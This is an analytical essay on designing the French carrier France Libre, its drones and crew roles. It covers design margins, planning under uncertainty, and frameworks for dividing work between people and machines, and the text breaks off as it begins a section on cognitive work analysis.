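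Like SIPRI, they attribute autonomy to particular functions rather than whole vehicles. They therefore find the distinction between humans in, on and over the loop too crude, although the navy used a version of it to organise SIGNAL.

In Corman and Lavernhe's view, machines are often faster than people, never tire, can coordinate in large numbers, and can take risks that no commander would ask of a crew. For example, an uncrewed missile barge that has run out of missiles could go forward as a decoy. Corman and Lavernhe also list disadvantages: dependence on networks, algorithms that cope badly with surprises, and faults that are harder to notice once computers have replaced the people on watch. People also risk losing track of the situation, even when they fully trust the system. Programming and maintaining the machines takes so many skilled people that autonomy does not always reduce staffing.

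Their first recommendation is to settle doctrine before technology. They argue that similar machines have had very different effects in different navies, and that manufacturers currently push autonomy harder than users ask for it. A navy that buys drones to make up for missing ships and sailors is likely to be disappointed. French senators were bolder two months later, when the Sénat (2026) published their call to make robotisation the backbone of the armed forces.

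Putting doctrine first would require planners to specify the task before choosing the machine. Doctrine can no longer shape the hull, because construction had started two months before the paper appeared, but it could still shape the air wing and the software. Putting doctrine first is also hard to fully combine with the paper's aim of letting roles develop through use, because a navy cannot finish its drone doctrine while it is still learning what the drones can do. A provisional doctrine, revised after each round of trials, would allow both.

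Corman and Lavernhe also advise against aiming for a very high level of autonomy at the start. They prefer partial automation, more advanced for some functions than others, and cite the US Navy's MQ-25 refuelling drone as a first step towards more ambitious aircraft. But they expect combat drones to land on the new carrier with full autonomy, even in zero visibility. These positions are compatible because landing on a deck has a clear measure of success and engineers can rehearse it thousands of times, which is much less true of choosing a target. This advice settles what the first drones should do, but not how much computing power and cooling the ship should keep free for later ones.

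Their firmest recommendation is that navies should not build vehicles that can sail or fly with or without a crew. Accommodating people makes each vehicle heavier and more expensive, so the navy can afford fewer of them. This recommendation settles more of the hardware than any of the others, because a cockpit is hard to add to a drone later. It also means that if the mission autonomy disappoints, a pilot can't fly the aircraft instead, and it stays in the hangar. On France Libre, the navy could then fill the drones' places in the air wing with Rafales, provided that it still had enough aircraft and trained pilots.

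The paper also recommends machines that do one job very well. Versatility would come from linking them, or from carrying several kinds aboard a crewed ship. A large carrier suits this idea, although the extra types would fill its workshops. Dassault seems to be taking the opposite approach with its combat drone, which it promises will be "highly versatile". Specialised machines also rely more on the network, which Corman and Lavernhe name as the first weakness of autonomous systems. They want machines that benefit from a network without depending on it too much. But they accept that a machine that can do everything alone is heavier and more expensive, so someone still has to decide how much each drone should be able to do when its link fails.

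Cost is a similar problem for their advice to favour lethal machines that the navy can afford to lose. They acknowledge that combat drones often cost more than crewed fighters for similar missions. A stealthy aircraft that must also withstand catapult launches and deck landings is unlikely to be cheap. If the navy bought drones that it expected to lose, it would have to store replacements aboard or, as they suggest, 3D-print some equipment near the front. Either would take space that the current figures do not show.

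To keep costs down, Corman and Lavernhe want to separate software from hardware. The navy could then change a drone's payload without redesigning the whole machine, and add autonomy in blocks that people can understand and learn to trust one at a time. Steeris already does some of this for controlling drones from a ship. The software inside a combat drone is harder to separate because it has to work with that aircraft's sensors and flight controls. Corman and Lavernhe do not say who should own the interfaces between them.

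Finally, they expect functions to pass gradually from people to machines as sailors experiment with the machines and gain confidence in them. The navy's acoustic centre is a good example on land. Vaujour said AI let the centre process forty times as much sound without extra staff, but human experts still had to tell the sound of a service hatch from that of a torpedo tube opening.

Iteration lets planners start before they know the final division of roles. But Corman and Lavernhe don't say how much confidence is needed to move a function from sailors to a system, or who decides. They also don't describe moving a function back. Sailors may come to trust a system because it has worked in easy conditions, then need to take the task back when conditions get worse. They can do that only if the crew has kept the skills, the consoles and enough people.

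The paper predicts that fewer sailors will be at sea by 2040, though they will still be essential for managing what the machines cannot. After that, their role will probably shrink. If this is right, France Libre will have too many berths later in its life. That would be a fairly minor mistake, since a navy can convert empty cabins much more easily than it can find room for another hundred people.

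### What the loss of the joint fighter changed

Abandoning SCAF's fighter has not visibly changed the ship. Naval Group gave the same displacement and length in July 2026 as Lavernhe had fourteen months earlier. The air wings planned for 2038 and 2040 are also unchanged, because they rely on the Rafale F5, which France expects to keep in front-line service until about 2060. The DGA published its request for carrier drone proposals the day before Macron and Friedrich Merz decided to abandon the fighter, so the search for a drone did not depend on that decision.

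The plan for 2045 was set back the most. It no longer has its main fighter, which was also supposed to launch some of the teammates. The Airbus Wingman is also more doubtful now that France and Germany are looking for separate aircraft to lead it.

The ship's design now limits the aircraft's more than the reverse. TWZ expected the joint fighter to weigh about 33 tons, compared with about 27 for a fully loaded Rafale, and each of the carrier's lifts can raise 40 tons. A French successor has to stay within limits like this because Dassault's proposed demonstrator would not fly before 2031 or 2032, when the yard will already be working on the hull. If the demonstrator showed that the aircraft needed to be much heavier, the designers would have to change the aircraft rather than the ship.

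A national fighter has one advantage for the navy, because France no longer has to persuade Germany and Spain to share a design that can operate from a carrier. Such a design needs stronger landing gear and a sturdier airframe, which add weight and cost. However, France may have to pay for the development alone.

For the people aboard, the biggest change may be how long the Rafale and its combat drone must work together. Under the 2045 plan, they would have had about five years together before the new fighter arrived. TWZ suggests that the Rafale needs a stealthy partner because it is not stealthy itself. If the French fighter comes late, Rafale pilots could still be sending a drone ahead of them well into the 2050s. The link between the two aircraft, and what the drone can do without it, would then matter more.

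## Which choices must be made early, and which can wait?

The aircraft lifts on France Libre limit the weight of a fighter that nobody has designed yet, because the navy had to choose the lifts first. Planners can sort a platform's choices by how hard they would be to reverse, then take the most care over the hardest and put off the easiest. The table sorts the choices for a carrier and its aircraft in this way.

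| Choices | What it takes to change them later | What they settle about people |
|---|---|---|
| Hull, reactors, catapults, berths, cockpit seats | Years in a dockyard, or a new ship or aircraft | How many people can live aboard or share the work in the cockpit |
| Electrical power, cooling, antennas, data links | A long refit | Whether operators can work from the ship, from another aircraft or from land |
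| Computers | A short refit, if there is enough power, cooling and space | Which tasks software can do aboard |
| Software and procedures | Weeks or months, plus testing and training | Who does each task from day to day |

In *Flexibility in Early Stage Design of US Navy Ships*, Page (2011) explains why naval architects have to settle the first group so early. They estimate the hull, weights and power in turn, then repeat the cycle with better figures, but later rounds rarely change the ship drastically. Once construction has started, a change can be too expensive to make, as Britain found when it gave up fitting catapults to its new carriers. Page puts the average time from the start of an American warship programme to the first delivery at about 12 years, so computers chosen at the start would be very old by the time the navy received the ship.

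### The choices about people

The number of berths limits how much work the navy can later hand back to people. Suppose planners expect two people at a time to direct the carrier's combat drones, and trials later show that it takes twelve. If the crew works in three watches, the ten extra posts require thirty more people and thirty more berths.

The number of cockpit seats determines even more. A second seat lets someone aboard the fighter direct the teammates without also having to fly, but it makes the aircraft heavier and more expensive. A two-seat fighter can fly with the back seat empty, while adding a seat to a finished fighter means redesigning much of it.

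Designers need to settle power and communication links before computers, because a faster processor is useless in a compartment that can't run or cool it. The Ministère des Armées noted in its 2019 strategy that deployed military systems usually have little energy and slow links to each other and to data centres. If the carrier's links are slow, most of the analysis must be done on board, so the ship will also need berths for analysts. Antennas are particularly hard to add later because weight high on a ship makes it less stable.

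*White paper* (2026), on software-defined defence, calls software "the primary determinant of military capability" and proposes a continuous loop of design, verification, deployment and operation. If that is right, planners can leave the most important part of the platform until last. But the paper also distinguishes methods that civilian industry has validated from those not yet proven under attack or military certification. Software that must pass this certification may take much longer to change than the table suggests.

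The order has other exceptions. A data format is only software, but if five navies share it, all five have to agree to change it. Skills are a more important exception. A navy can hand sonar analysis to a program in one update, but if it then stops training analysts, rebuilding that expertise will take years. It should take about as much care over ending a specialism as over choosing the size of the hull.

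### Finding the assumptions

Sorting choices shows planners which ones need care, but not what to choose. Davis (2012) reviews two decades of work on this problem at RAND, a research institute that advises the US armed forces. Much of that work concerns "deep uncertainty", in which planners cannot agree on how likely different futures are, or sometimes even on which futures to consider.

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method that RAND developed while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The army had been extending current trends into a likely future, which is a poor guide when the world changes abruptly. The new method starts instead from a plan that already exists and asks what has to be true for it to work. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, sets out five steps, illustrated here with an invented plan for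 the carrier's drones:

1. List the plan's assumptions, including those nobody wrote down. One might be that a single operator on the ship can supervise two combat drones.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both "load-bearing", because the plan depends on them, and vulnerable, because a plausible event could break them.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is failing. Here it might be several trials in a row in which each drone needed its own operator.
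4. Take shaping actions to help the assumption hold, such as paying for better displays and alerts.
5. Take hedging actions in case it fails anyway, such as running power and data cables to a briefing room that could hold more consoles.

The hedging step requires the most imagination. Dewar and his colleagues recommend inventing a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed, then working out what the organisation would wish it had done. In the carrier's case, planners assumed that France, Germany and Spain would together build a fighter for the 2045 air wing, but by 2025 that assumption was plainly vulnerable. The Rafale F5 became their hedge, whether or not anyone had planned it.

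Dewar gives an example from 1987, when analysts noticed that a proposed military doctrine rested on an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The doctrine's writers then addressed the assumption explicitly. The example shows that the method can find a hidden assumption, but because the lead lasted, it does not show that finding the assumption prevented any harm. Dewar and colleagues accept that a planning method cannot be proven to work in the short term, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful.

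They also say that it works better on mature plans, because a tentative plan with no limit on resources seldom reveals the important trade-offs. It therefore suits France Libre better than the French fighter that may one day fly from it. A large plan can have hundreds of assumptions, though, and the method produces more possible hedges than any navy could afford, so planners still have to work out which ones are worth the money.

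### Trying designs in many futures

Robust decision making compares designs by simulation. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as using computers to make better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts start with a few candidate designs and a simple model of each one's cost and performance. They run every design through thousands of combinations of conditions, look for the ones in which it does badly, then alter the designs and run them again. The planners still have to choose a design, but they can see which conditions each one handles badly.

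For a carrier's control room, the analysts might vary the number of drones, the reliability of the links and the number of drones one person can supervise. A room with twenty consoles might do well except when the links are poor and the drones also need close supervision. That combination would look rare if the analysts treated the two conditions as independent, but jamming in battle could easily cause both, so the planners would be wise to take it seriously.

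Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied the method to the mix of air-delivered munitions that the United States should buy. They looked for a mix that would perform well across a wide range of threats and budgets. RAND describes the work as a proof of concept. Munitions are also an easier case than ships, because planners can correct a bad mix in later orders, while France is buying one carrier.

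*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments use robust decision making to prepare for emergencies involving AI. It suggests giving priority to capabilities that are valuable in many futures or that protect cheaply against the worst ones. A ship designer could use both tests. Spare electrical power passes the first because it could serve weapons, sensors or computers. A simple backup control position, useful only if the main control room is lost, might pass the second.

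A ship is hard to simulate because its parts depend on one another. *Optimizing Flexible Complex Systems with Coupled and Co-Evolving Subsystems under Operational Uncertainties* (2025) studies systems that engineers build in stages, with some flexibility included at the start. It calls finding the best design "extremely challenging" when the parts are coupled, because the engineers must coordinate the design and timing of each part. On a carrier, for example, extra computer racks are useless without extra cooling. The paper demonstrates a way to reduce the computation, but it tests the method on cases with two stages, and a carrier would go through more than two in forty years.

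### Planning a sequence of steps

Dutch water planners have another approach, called adaptive pathways. They used to base their plans on official climate scenarios, and had to revise the plans whenever new scenarios came out. So they began to ask how much change each measure could withstand, regardless of when that change came. A dike might be good enough until the sea has risen by one metre, which could happen in 2070 or in 2120. A measure reaches its "tipping point" when it no longer meets its objective.

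Planners find the tipping point of each measure and work out which measures could follow it. They draw the possible sequences much like a metro map, on which some lines meet and others reach a dead end. Then they choose first steps that keep the better sequences open and decide what to monitor so they know when to change.

Cooling for a carrier's computers shows how this separates early choices from late ones. Suppose the ship starts with enough cooling for two megawatts of computing. As the load approaches that limit, the navy could do one of three things:

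- It could buy more efficient computers, if they exist by then.
- It could move some of the processing ashore, if the links are good enough.
- It could install another cooling plant, if the builders left a space for it and a route to get it there without cutting through decks.

Only the space and the route have to be in the design before the yard starts building the hull. The navy can buy the plant later, and may never need it.

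The warning has to come early enough to act on. If a new plant takes four years to order and install, and the ship is in dock for a long refit only once or twice a decade, the navy may have to decide while the load is still well below the limit. It should watch the ordinary load on hot days, because a breakdown in battle would come too late to serve as a warning. The navy will need similar triggers for changing the crew's jobs.

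Adaptive pathways suit water management better than military planning in one respect, which is how much warning planners get. Sea level rises slowly and mostly in one direction, so water planners usually have years. An enemy can learn to jam a data link in a few months and may conceal this until the fighting starts. The method is therefore more reliable for decisions about heat, power and crew numbers than for decisions about anything an opponent can attack.

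### What a design margin is worth

Engineers can also treat flexibility as an option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later at some cost. In the standard example, the owner of a multi-storey car park builds fewer floors than the forecast suggests, but makes the columns and foundations strong enough to add more if demand grows. When researchers simulated thousands of possible futures for one such car park, the smaller, stronger building earned more on average than one built to the forecast size, and cost less to begin with.

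Page, whose thesis adviser Richard de Neufville helped develop this approach, proposes treating a warship's design margins the same way. The US Navy already reserves 10% of a surface combatant's weight for later growth, and 7.5% of a carrier's, which would be nearly 6,000 tonnes on a 78,000-tonne ship. It has also traditionally assumed that demand for electricity grows by 1% a year over the first two thirds of a ship's life, or about a third in total for a ship that serves 45 years. This rule of thumb predates the current demand for computing aboard ships, which could well grow in larger jumps.

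Page then modelled two warships. One was fully equipped at the start but hard to modify, while the other started with less equipment and had an architecture designed for change. On average, the flexible ship cost less to build, cost 9% less to modernise, and ended its life more capable. When Page repeated the comparison under 64 combinations of assumptions, the flexible ship was clearly better in 55, less clearly better in five, and worse in four.

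The 86% figure is not the probability that flexibility will pay off, because nobody knows how likely each combination is. The main version of the model also assumes that modifying the flexible ship costs only 60% as much as modifying the rigid one, and its figures depend partly on Page's own opinion of the ships' capability. In the four reversed cases, flexibility saved nothing on later modifications, installing equipment in service was expensive, and the price of added capability rose steeply, so it was better to buy as much as possible at the start. When Page reduced the cost of modifying the flexible ship to 85% of the rigid one's in the worst case, flexibility became worthwhile again. A navy should therefore ask its shipyard how much a particular margin would save before relying on the general result.

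A simpler calculation works for a single margin. Suppose, using invented figures, that leaving spare power, cooling and space for computers adds €100 million to the price of a ship. If the navy turns out to need much more computing in 15 years, the refit would cost €150 million with the margin and €700 million without it.

| | No need for more computing | Need arises in year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| With the margin | €100 million | €250 million |
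| Without the margin | Nothing | €700 million |

The margin saves €550 million on the refit if the need arises, so it pays if the chance of need is above 100/550, or about 18%. But a saving 15 years away is worth less than the same sum today. Discounted at 3% a year, the €550 million is worth about €353 million now, and the chance of need has to exceed 28%. At 5%, the chance has to exceed 38%.

The comparison should also include the option of going without the extra computing, because even these thresholds are too low if the navy would refuse to pay for the expensive refit. Suppose the computing is worth only €400 million to the navy. With the margin, it would pay €150 million for it, a gain of €250 million. The chance of need would then have to exceed 40%, or 62% after discounting at 3%, to justify the margin.

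### Objections to paying for margins

The planners can only guess the probability of needing the margin, but they only need to judge whether it is above or below the 28% threshold. It would be hard to argue that a ship due to serve until the 2080s has less than a 28% chance of needing more computing, but it is much less certain to need this particular margin. If the chance of needing more computing is 70%, and there is a one-in-three chance that the new computers will need the extra power and cooling, the chance of needing the margin is about 23%. That is below the threshold, so the margin isn't worth buying.

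Planners can also compare the worst mistakes without using probabilities. If they buy the margin and never need it, they waste €100 million. If they leave it out and do need it, they spend €450 million more than they had to, or about €253 million in today's money at 3%. This comparison favours the margin, but a navy that always chose this way would buy nearly every margin. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, emphasises using several models and involving the people concerned in the analysis. Sailors, engineers and budget officials could each estimate the probability that the margin will be needed. If all their estimates were above the threshold, their disagreement would not change the decision.

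Budget cuts are a more serious problem. An official who removes the margin saves €100 million now, but somebody else has to pay €700 million 15 years later. Page observes that most American programme managers focus on justifying current costs to Congress and give little or no explicit value to future options. More than a decade later, Hein (2022), in *Quantifying Flexibility in Naval Ship Design*, finds that the US Navy still has no robust method of designing for flexibility and no recognised measures of it. Without such measures, it is hard to defend a margin against a cut whose savings are known.

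Other equipment can also use up the margin during construction, after the navy has paid for the margin. If the margin has only a 60% chance of surviving until year 15, the chance of needing it must exceed 47%, instead of 28%, to justify buying it, unless the other equipment was worth the space. A programme can reduce this risk by recording what each margin is for and requiring senior approval to use it for anything else, which would at least force officials to compare the present saving with the later cost.

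Flexibility that nobody uses still adds to the purchase price, and Page notes that margins also add weight and take up space. This matters most in a fighter, where empty volume and oversized cooling reduce range or payload on every flight, so aircraft designers have good reason to keep margins smaller than those on a carrier. A ship has more room for margins with several uses. An empty compartment with power and cooling can hold computers, or consoles if the drones turn out to need more operators. Trainees can use spare berths until a larger crew needs them.

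## Can planners divide work by what humans and machines are each good at?

Whether a carrier's spare compartment ends up holding computers or consoles depends on whether machines or people do the work. The obvious way to decide is to give each task to whichever does it better. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) tried to establish which that was by comparing people with machines on eleven points. Paul Fitts, an American psychologist, edited the report and wrote it with nine colleagues to plan research on air traffic control.

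| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Remembering a great deal for years, and recalling what matters | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
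| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

Engineers still call this the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Taken literally, it means designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. But Fitts and his colleagues compared people only with "present-day machines", and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. France Libre's planners would have to list the strengths of machines that do not exist yet.

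### Three entries at the end of 2026

Fitts listed detecting faint signals as a human strength because the eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night, and no microphone in 1951 was as sensitive as the ear to faint sounds. Software has since taken over most of the searching for signals at the French navy's acoustic centre, though analysts still do some of the work of recognising them.

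Inductive reasoning means forming general principles from many observations, and in 1951 nobody had built a machine that could do it. Machine learning does a version of this when it finds patterns in examples. By the end of 2026, AI systems had also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which takes new ideas as well as accurate deduction. Inductive reasoning has therefore largely moved from the human column to the machine column, at least where somebody can check the answer, which a commander inferring an enemy's intentions from a few radar tracks cannot do.

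Improvisation is harder to assign to either humans or machines. Fitts wrote that a machine will attempt only as many kinds of solution as its designer planned for. That is no longer true of AI agents, which write their own programs and try another approach when one fails. But software that improvises loses some of the uniformity that made machines attractive for routine work. A navy may not be able to get a combat drone that both copes with surprises, which Fitts treated as a human strength, and behaves identically on every flight, which he treated as a machine strength.

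*Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (de Winter and Hancock, 2015) found that people already considered machines better than humans at detection, perception and long-term memory, the reverse of Fitts's view. This was a survey of beliefs, so it did not measure what machines could do.

### What survives of the list

De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They treat it as a scientific theory of what gets automated, and think it captures the main regularity, that engineers automate a task once machines outperform people at it. They praise its simplicity and argue that more detailed models usually apply to fewer cases. But a theory that explains past automation is of limited use to a planner who doesn't know what machines will do well in 2040.

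Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list". He also noticed that if psychologists understood exactly how a person performs a task, engineers could in principle build a machine to perform it. The list's human column therefore partly records what nobody understands yet. Machine learning has made that column even less stable, because engineers can now train a system to do a task that they cannot describe.

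The report's observations about people have held up much better than its table. Fitts and his colleagues wrote that long periods of inactivity make people bored and inattentive, and that some fall asleep. They therefore considered monitoring one of the worst jobs to give someone who has to stay alert. A person can take over in an emergency only if they have already been following the situation, and a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose the skill of flying by hand.

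Even a practised response takes time. In one experiment that Fitts cites, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then let them see their instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start moving the controls.

As a remedy, the report proposed having machines monitor people, for example with equipment that would prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Under the French navy's SIGNAL strategy, sailors supervise machines instead, so the navy will have to deal with the boredom Fitts described, however good the machines become.

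### Ten levels, four stages

Fitts's list puts each ability on one side or the other. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at MIT, published a scale for sharing a decision between a person and a computer. They were studying remotely operated underwater vehicles. In its later and better-known wording, the scale has ten levels:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
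3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

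A single level of automation cannot describe a system that searches for targets by itself but needs human permission to fire. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore proposed grading automation separately at four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers using the scheme judge each grade mainly by how it affects people, including their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do.

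Defending a ship against a missile shows how this works. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ship's radar first detects the missile 25 kilometres away and the software needs 10 seconds to confirm the track. The crew wants to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship, and the interceptor takes 5 seconds to fly that far.

A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers the 20 kilometres in about 67 seconds. Subtracting 10 seconds for the track and 5 for the interceptor leaves 52 seconds for the decision. At 900 metres per second, the missile covers the distance in 22 seconds, which leaves 7 seconds for the decision. The table gives one plausible grading for each case.

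| Stage | Slow missile | Fast missile | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Level 7 | Level 7 | Decide beforehand when the radar may transmit, since transmitting can reveal the ship |
| Analysing it | Level 4: software proposes an identity | Level 7: software assigns an identity and informs the operator | Compare the identity with known friendly flights |
| Choosing an action | Level 5: a person approves the shot | Level 6: a person has a few seconds to veto it | Approve or veto |
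| Carrying it out | Level 7 | Level 7 | Stop any further shots |

The same crew in the same control room needs two ways to divide roles for one task. Several missiles arriving together would leave less time for each decision, and the law might rule out some grades of delegation whatever the speed.

The stages also affect one another. With the fast missile, the operator can veto the shot but has little time to check the software's identification. If the software has mistaken an airliner for a missile, a display that shows only "hostile" gives the operator no reason to object. Most of the judgement therefore happens in the analysis stage, even though the table puts the human decision in the next one.

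Some of the decision-making has also moved to before the attack. The captain has to decide where and under what conditions the software may fire, perhaps hours before any missile appears. This may be the most important human decision in the defence, but it is missing from the scale, which describes what happens once there is a choice to make.

### The case against dividing the work

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object to every method of dividing tasks between people and machines. They argue that such methods treat automation as a substitute for part of a person's work, when it actually transforms the work and forces people to change their skills and routines. On the imaginary ship, an operator who no longer identifies contacts has the new job of noticing when the software identifies one wrongly. After a few years without practice at reading the radar, the operator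 may be worse at this than someone who had been identifying contacts all along.

Parasuraman and colleagues had already accepted that automation changes human activity, which is why their scheme judges designs by their effects on people. The remaining disagreement is whether designers can predict these effects well enough to choose levels of automation in advance. It is hard to see how they could do so for a machine that nobody has built.

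In its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the US Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy because they direct attention to the computer instead of to how the person and the computer achieve something together. The Board wanted designers to state explicitly who has which thinking tasks and responsibilities, let these assignments vary between mission phases and levels of command, and make the resulting trade-offs visible.

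The board's objection applies more strongly to giving a whole vehicle a single level than to the four-stage scheme. But the missile example shows that grading each stage separately can also fail if a designer treats the grades as fixed. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The argument has continued in research on cars and drones. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a journal issue devoted to the problems with such frameworks.

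The loop terms are even coarser, and the ten levels support Corman and Lavernhe's complaint about them. A person who has to approve an action is in the loop at level 5, and one who can veto it is on the loop at level 6. At level 7, the term depends on whether the person can still stop the action after hearing about it. This is possible with a drone halfway to its target, but probably not with an interceptor that flies for only five seconds.

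Another criticism concerns how the comparison describes people. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that researchers have always compared humans and machines on technological terms, which rarely favour humans. As evidence, it attributes to Fitts the remark that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself." But the remark comes from an early nineteenth-century textbook quoted in the foreword to Fitts's report, and the passage goes on to rank the worker above every other instrument. Six of Fitts's eleven entries also favour people. The paper's criticism of the terms is fairer, since most of the entries describe people as if they were components that detect, store and respond.

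Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues (2002), in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*, answered the Fitts list with an "Un-Fitts list", which starts from the limits of machines and sets out what they need people for, such as keeping them matched to the real world. This corrects the original list's emphasis on human weakness, but it describes the limits of machines in 2002, so it goes out of date in the same way.

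De Winter and Dodou reply that designers cannot use theories of cooperation to decide whether to automate a particular function, and that these theories are difficult to prove wrong. They have a point. Dekker and Woods want designers to ask how to make people and automation "get along together", but an engineer who asks this still needs to know what to put on the screen.

### Observing, predicting and directing

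In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) try to turn cooperation into something an engineer can build. They start from interdependence, the relationships through which people and machines manage their reliance on one another. Some are necessary, as when a robot cannot open a door without help. Others are optional but useful, such as giving a warning or a progress report. Planners who consider only who can do a task would miss the optional relationships, which Johnson and colleagues suspect often distinguish great teams from good ones.

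They give three requirements, each of which applies in both directions:

- **Observability:** each party can see the relevant parts of the other's condition, and what the other knows about the task and its surroundings.
- **Predictability:** each behaves predictably enough for the other to rely on it when planning.
- **Directability:** each can influence what the other does, through orders but also through suggestions and warnings.

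For the ship's missile defence, observability might mean that the operator can see why the software has classified a contact as hostile, and that the software has the flight plans of friendly aircraft. The operator should be able to predict what will make the software fire, and to direct it by marking a contact as friendly. The software could in turn direct the operator's attention to a doubtful contact. Johnson and colleagues recommend providing enough of each property rather than as much as possible, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

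Their evidence comes from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Human operators guided a simulated humanoid robot through tasks such as driving a car and attaching a hose to a tap, over a link with a delay of at least half a second. Twenty-six teams qualified, and Johnson's team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39.

The team learned most from a failure during development. It recorded the movements of a successful attempt to pick up the hose and had the robot replay them automatically. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not detect whether it had a proper grip and the operator had no chance to check. The engineers then let the operator watch the recording one step at a time, with a preview of each movement. This made the robot observable and predictable, but the operator still had to abandon the sequence after a mistake.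 The method became dependable only when the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

In the five hose runs of the competition, the team used 50 of these recorded sequences. Half ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered from all eight. The operator gave 99% of the arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen and the other 1% by controlling the joints individually. Johnson and colleagues report that without individual joint control they would have failed three of the five runs. A navy deciding which manual controls to remove should therefore be wary of judging a control by how often people use it.

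One victory is not a controlled experiment, because the teams also differed in their programmers and walking software. The contest also had no enemy. DARPA limited how much data teams could send, to encourage more autonomous robots, and Johnson's team accepted a penalty for sending more. A pilot whose teammate is being jammed can't choose to send more data. Once the link fails completely, neither can observe or direct the other through it, so they have to rely on predictability. The pilot needs to know in advance whether the teammate will continue, wait or return.

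### What helps before the machine exists

Johnson and colleagues had the operator recognise the hose because they predicted that software for this "would never be as reliable as the human". Few engineers would now plan on that, but the interface would still work if the software improved. The operator marked the hose by placing a virtual copy of it on the screen, then dragged the copy back into position whenever it drifted. Today a recognition program could place the copy, and the operator could still see where it was and correct it. The division of roles would change, but the operator and the machine would need much the same means of working together.

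This is the main advantage of the approach for a ship due in 2038. Suppose planners must specify now who will identify radar contacts in 2045. Using Fitts's list, they would assign the task to whichever turns out to be better at it, the human or the machine, which is sensible but gives the engineer nothing to build. Using the four-stage scheme, they could set the task at automation level 4. An engineer can build that, but the choice assumes the software will have a certain reliability, so the navy might later end up underusing good software or relying on bad software.

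A requirement based on interdependence could instead state that whichever party identifies a contact, the other must be able to see the evidence, know when the identification may change, and correct it. This applies whether a sailor is checking the software or the software is checking a sailor, so the hardware must include displays, controls and links in both directions. Johnson and colleagues expect their analysis to be revised as the design develops. How to turn it into a full design for a future system is a separate problem.

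Such a requirement could still exclude the best software. A future program might identify contacts more accurately than any sailor while giving evidence that no sailor could follow in time. The navy would then have to relax the requirement, restrict the program to cases where people have time to check it, or do without it. With 7 seconds to decide, people have to do most of the observing and directing before the missile appears, by running exercises and choosing settings.

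Recent research has not settled on a replacement for Fitts. Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, still credit people with adaptability, intuition and creativity, and machines with computing power and precision. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, studied the question in an experiment where a person and a robot shared a physical task. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, list role allocation among the field's main challenges. They also cite an earlier review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams, most of them done in laboratories. None of this work tests a division of roles over the decades a warship serves.

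Interdependence is therefore the best starting point when the machine's abilities are unknown, but a naval architect cannot use it to work out how many people to accommodate. Planners can still use the levels for that if they write them as a range. If identifying contacts might run anywhere from level 4 to level 7, the ship needs enough operators, consoles and berths for level 4, even if the software later runs mostly at level 7.

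## How are roles designed for a system that does not exist yet?

Planners need a list of tasks before they can give each task a range of automation levels. For a ship already at sea, analysts can make the list by watching the crew. A carrier due in 2038 has no crew yet, and a step-by-step procedure written today would depend on equipment that nobody has chosen.

Cognitive work analysis avoids this problem by starting from what the mission demands of anyone who carries it out. It came from Risø, a Danish laboratory that was preparing for nuclear power in the 1960s. Naikar (2012), in *Cognitive Work Analysis*, recounts how Jens Rasmussen's group there designed very reliable equipment and found that accidents still happened. The group studied 129 cases from nuclear plants and air transport, and attributed about three quarters of them to human error. People made these errors in situations that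 designers could not have foreseen or written procedures for, but in nearly every case they could have coped if they had known the system's actual state.

Rasmussen described the limits on the work rather than the steps. A pilot, for example, can search an area in any order but cannot burn more fuel than the aircraft carries. Naikar and Elix (2016), in *Integrated System Design*, contrast this approach with methods that describe how people should work or how they work now. Limits are easier to state than steps for a system that nobody has built, because many of them come from the mission, the law or physics.

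### From purposes to people

The analysis has five steps. Several examples below come from Elix and Naikar's *Designing for Adaptation in Workers' Individual Behaviours and Collective Structures*, which examines how the crew of a P-8A maritime patrol aircraft could launch and operate an uncrewed aircraft in flight.

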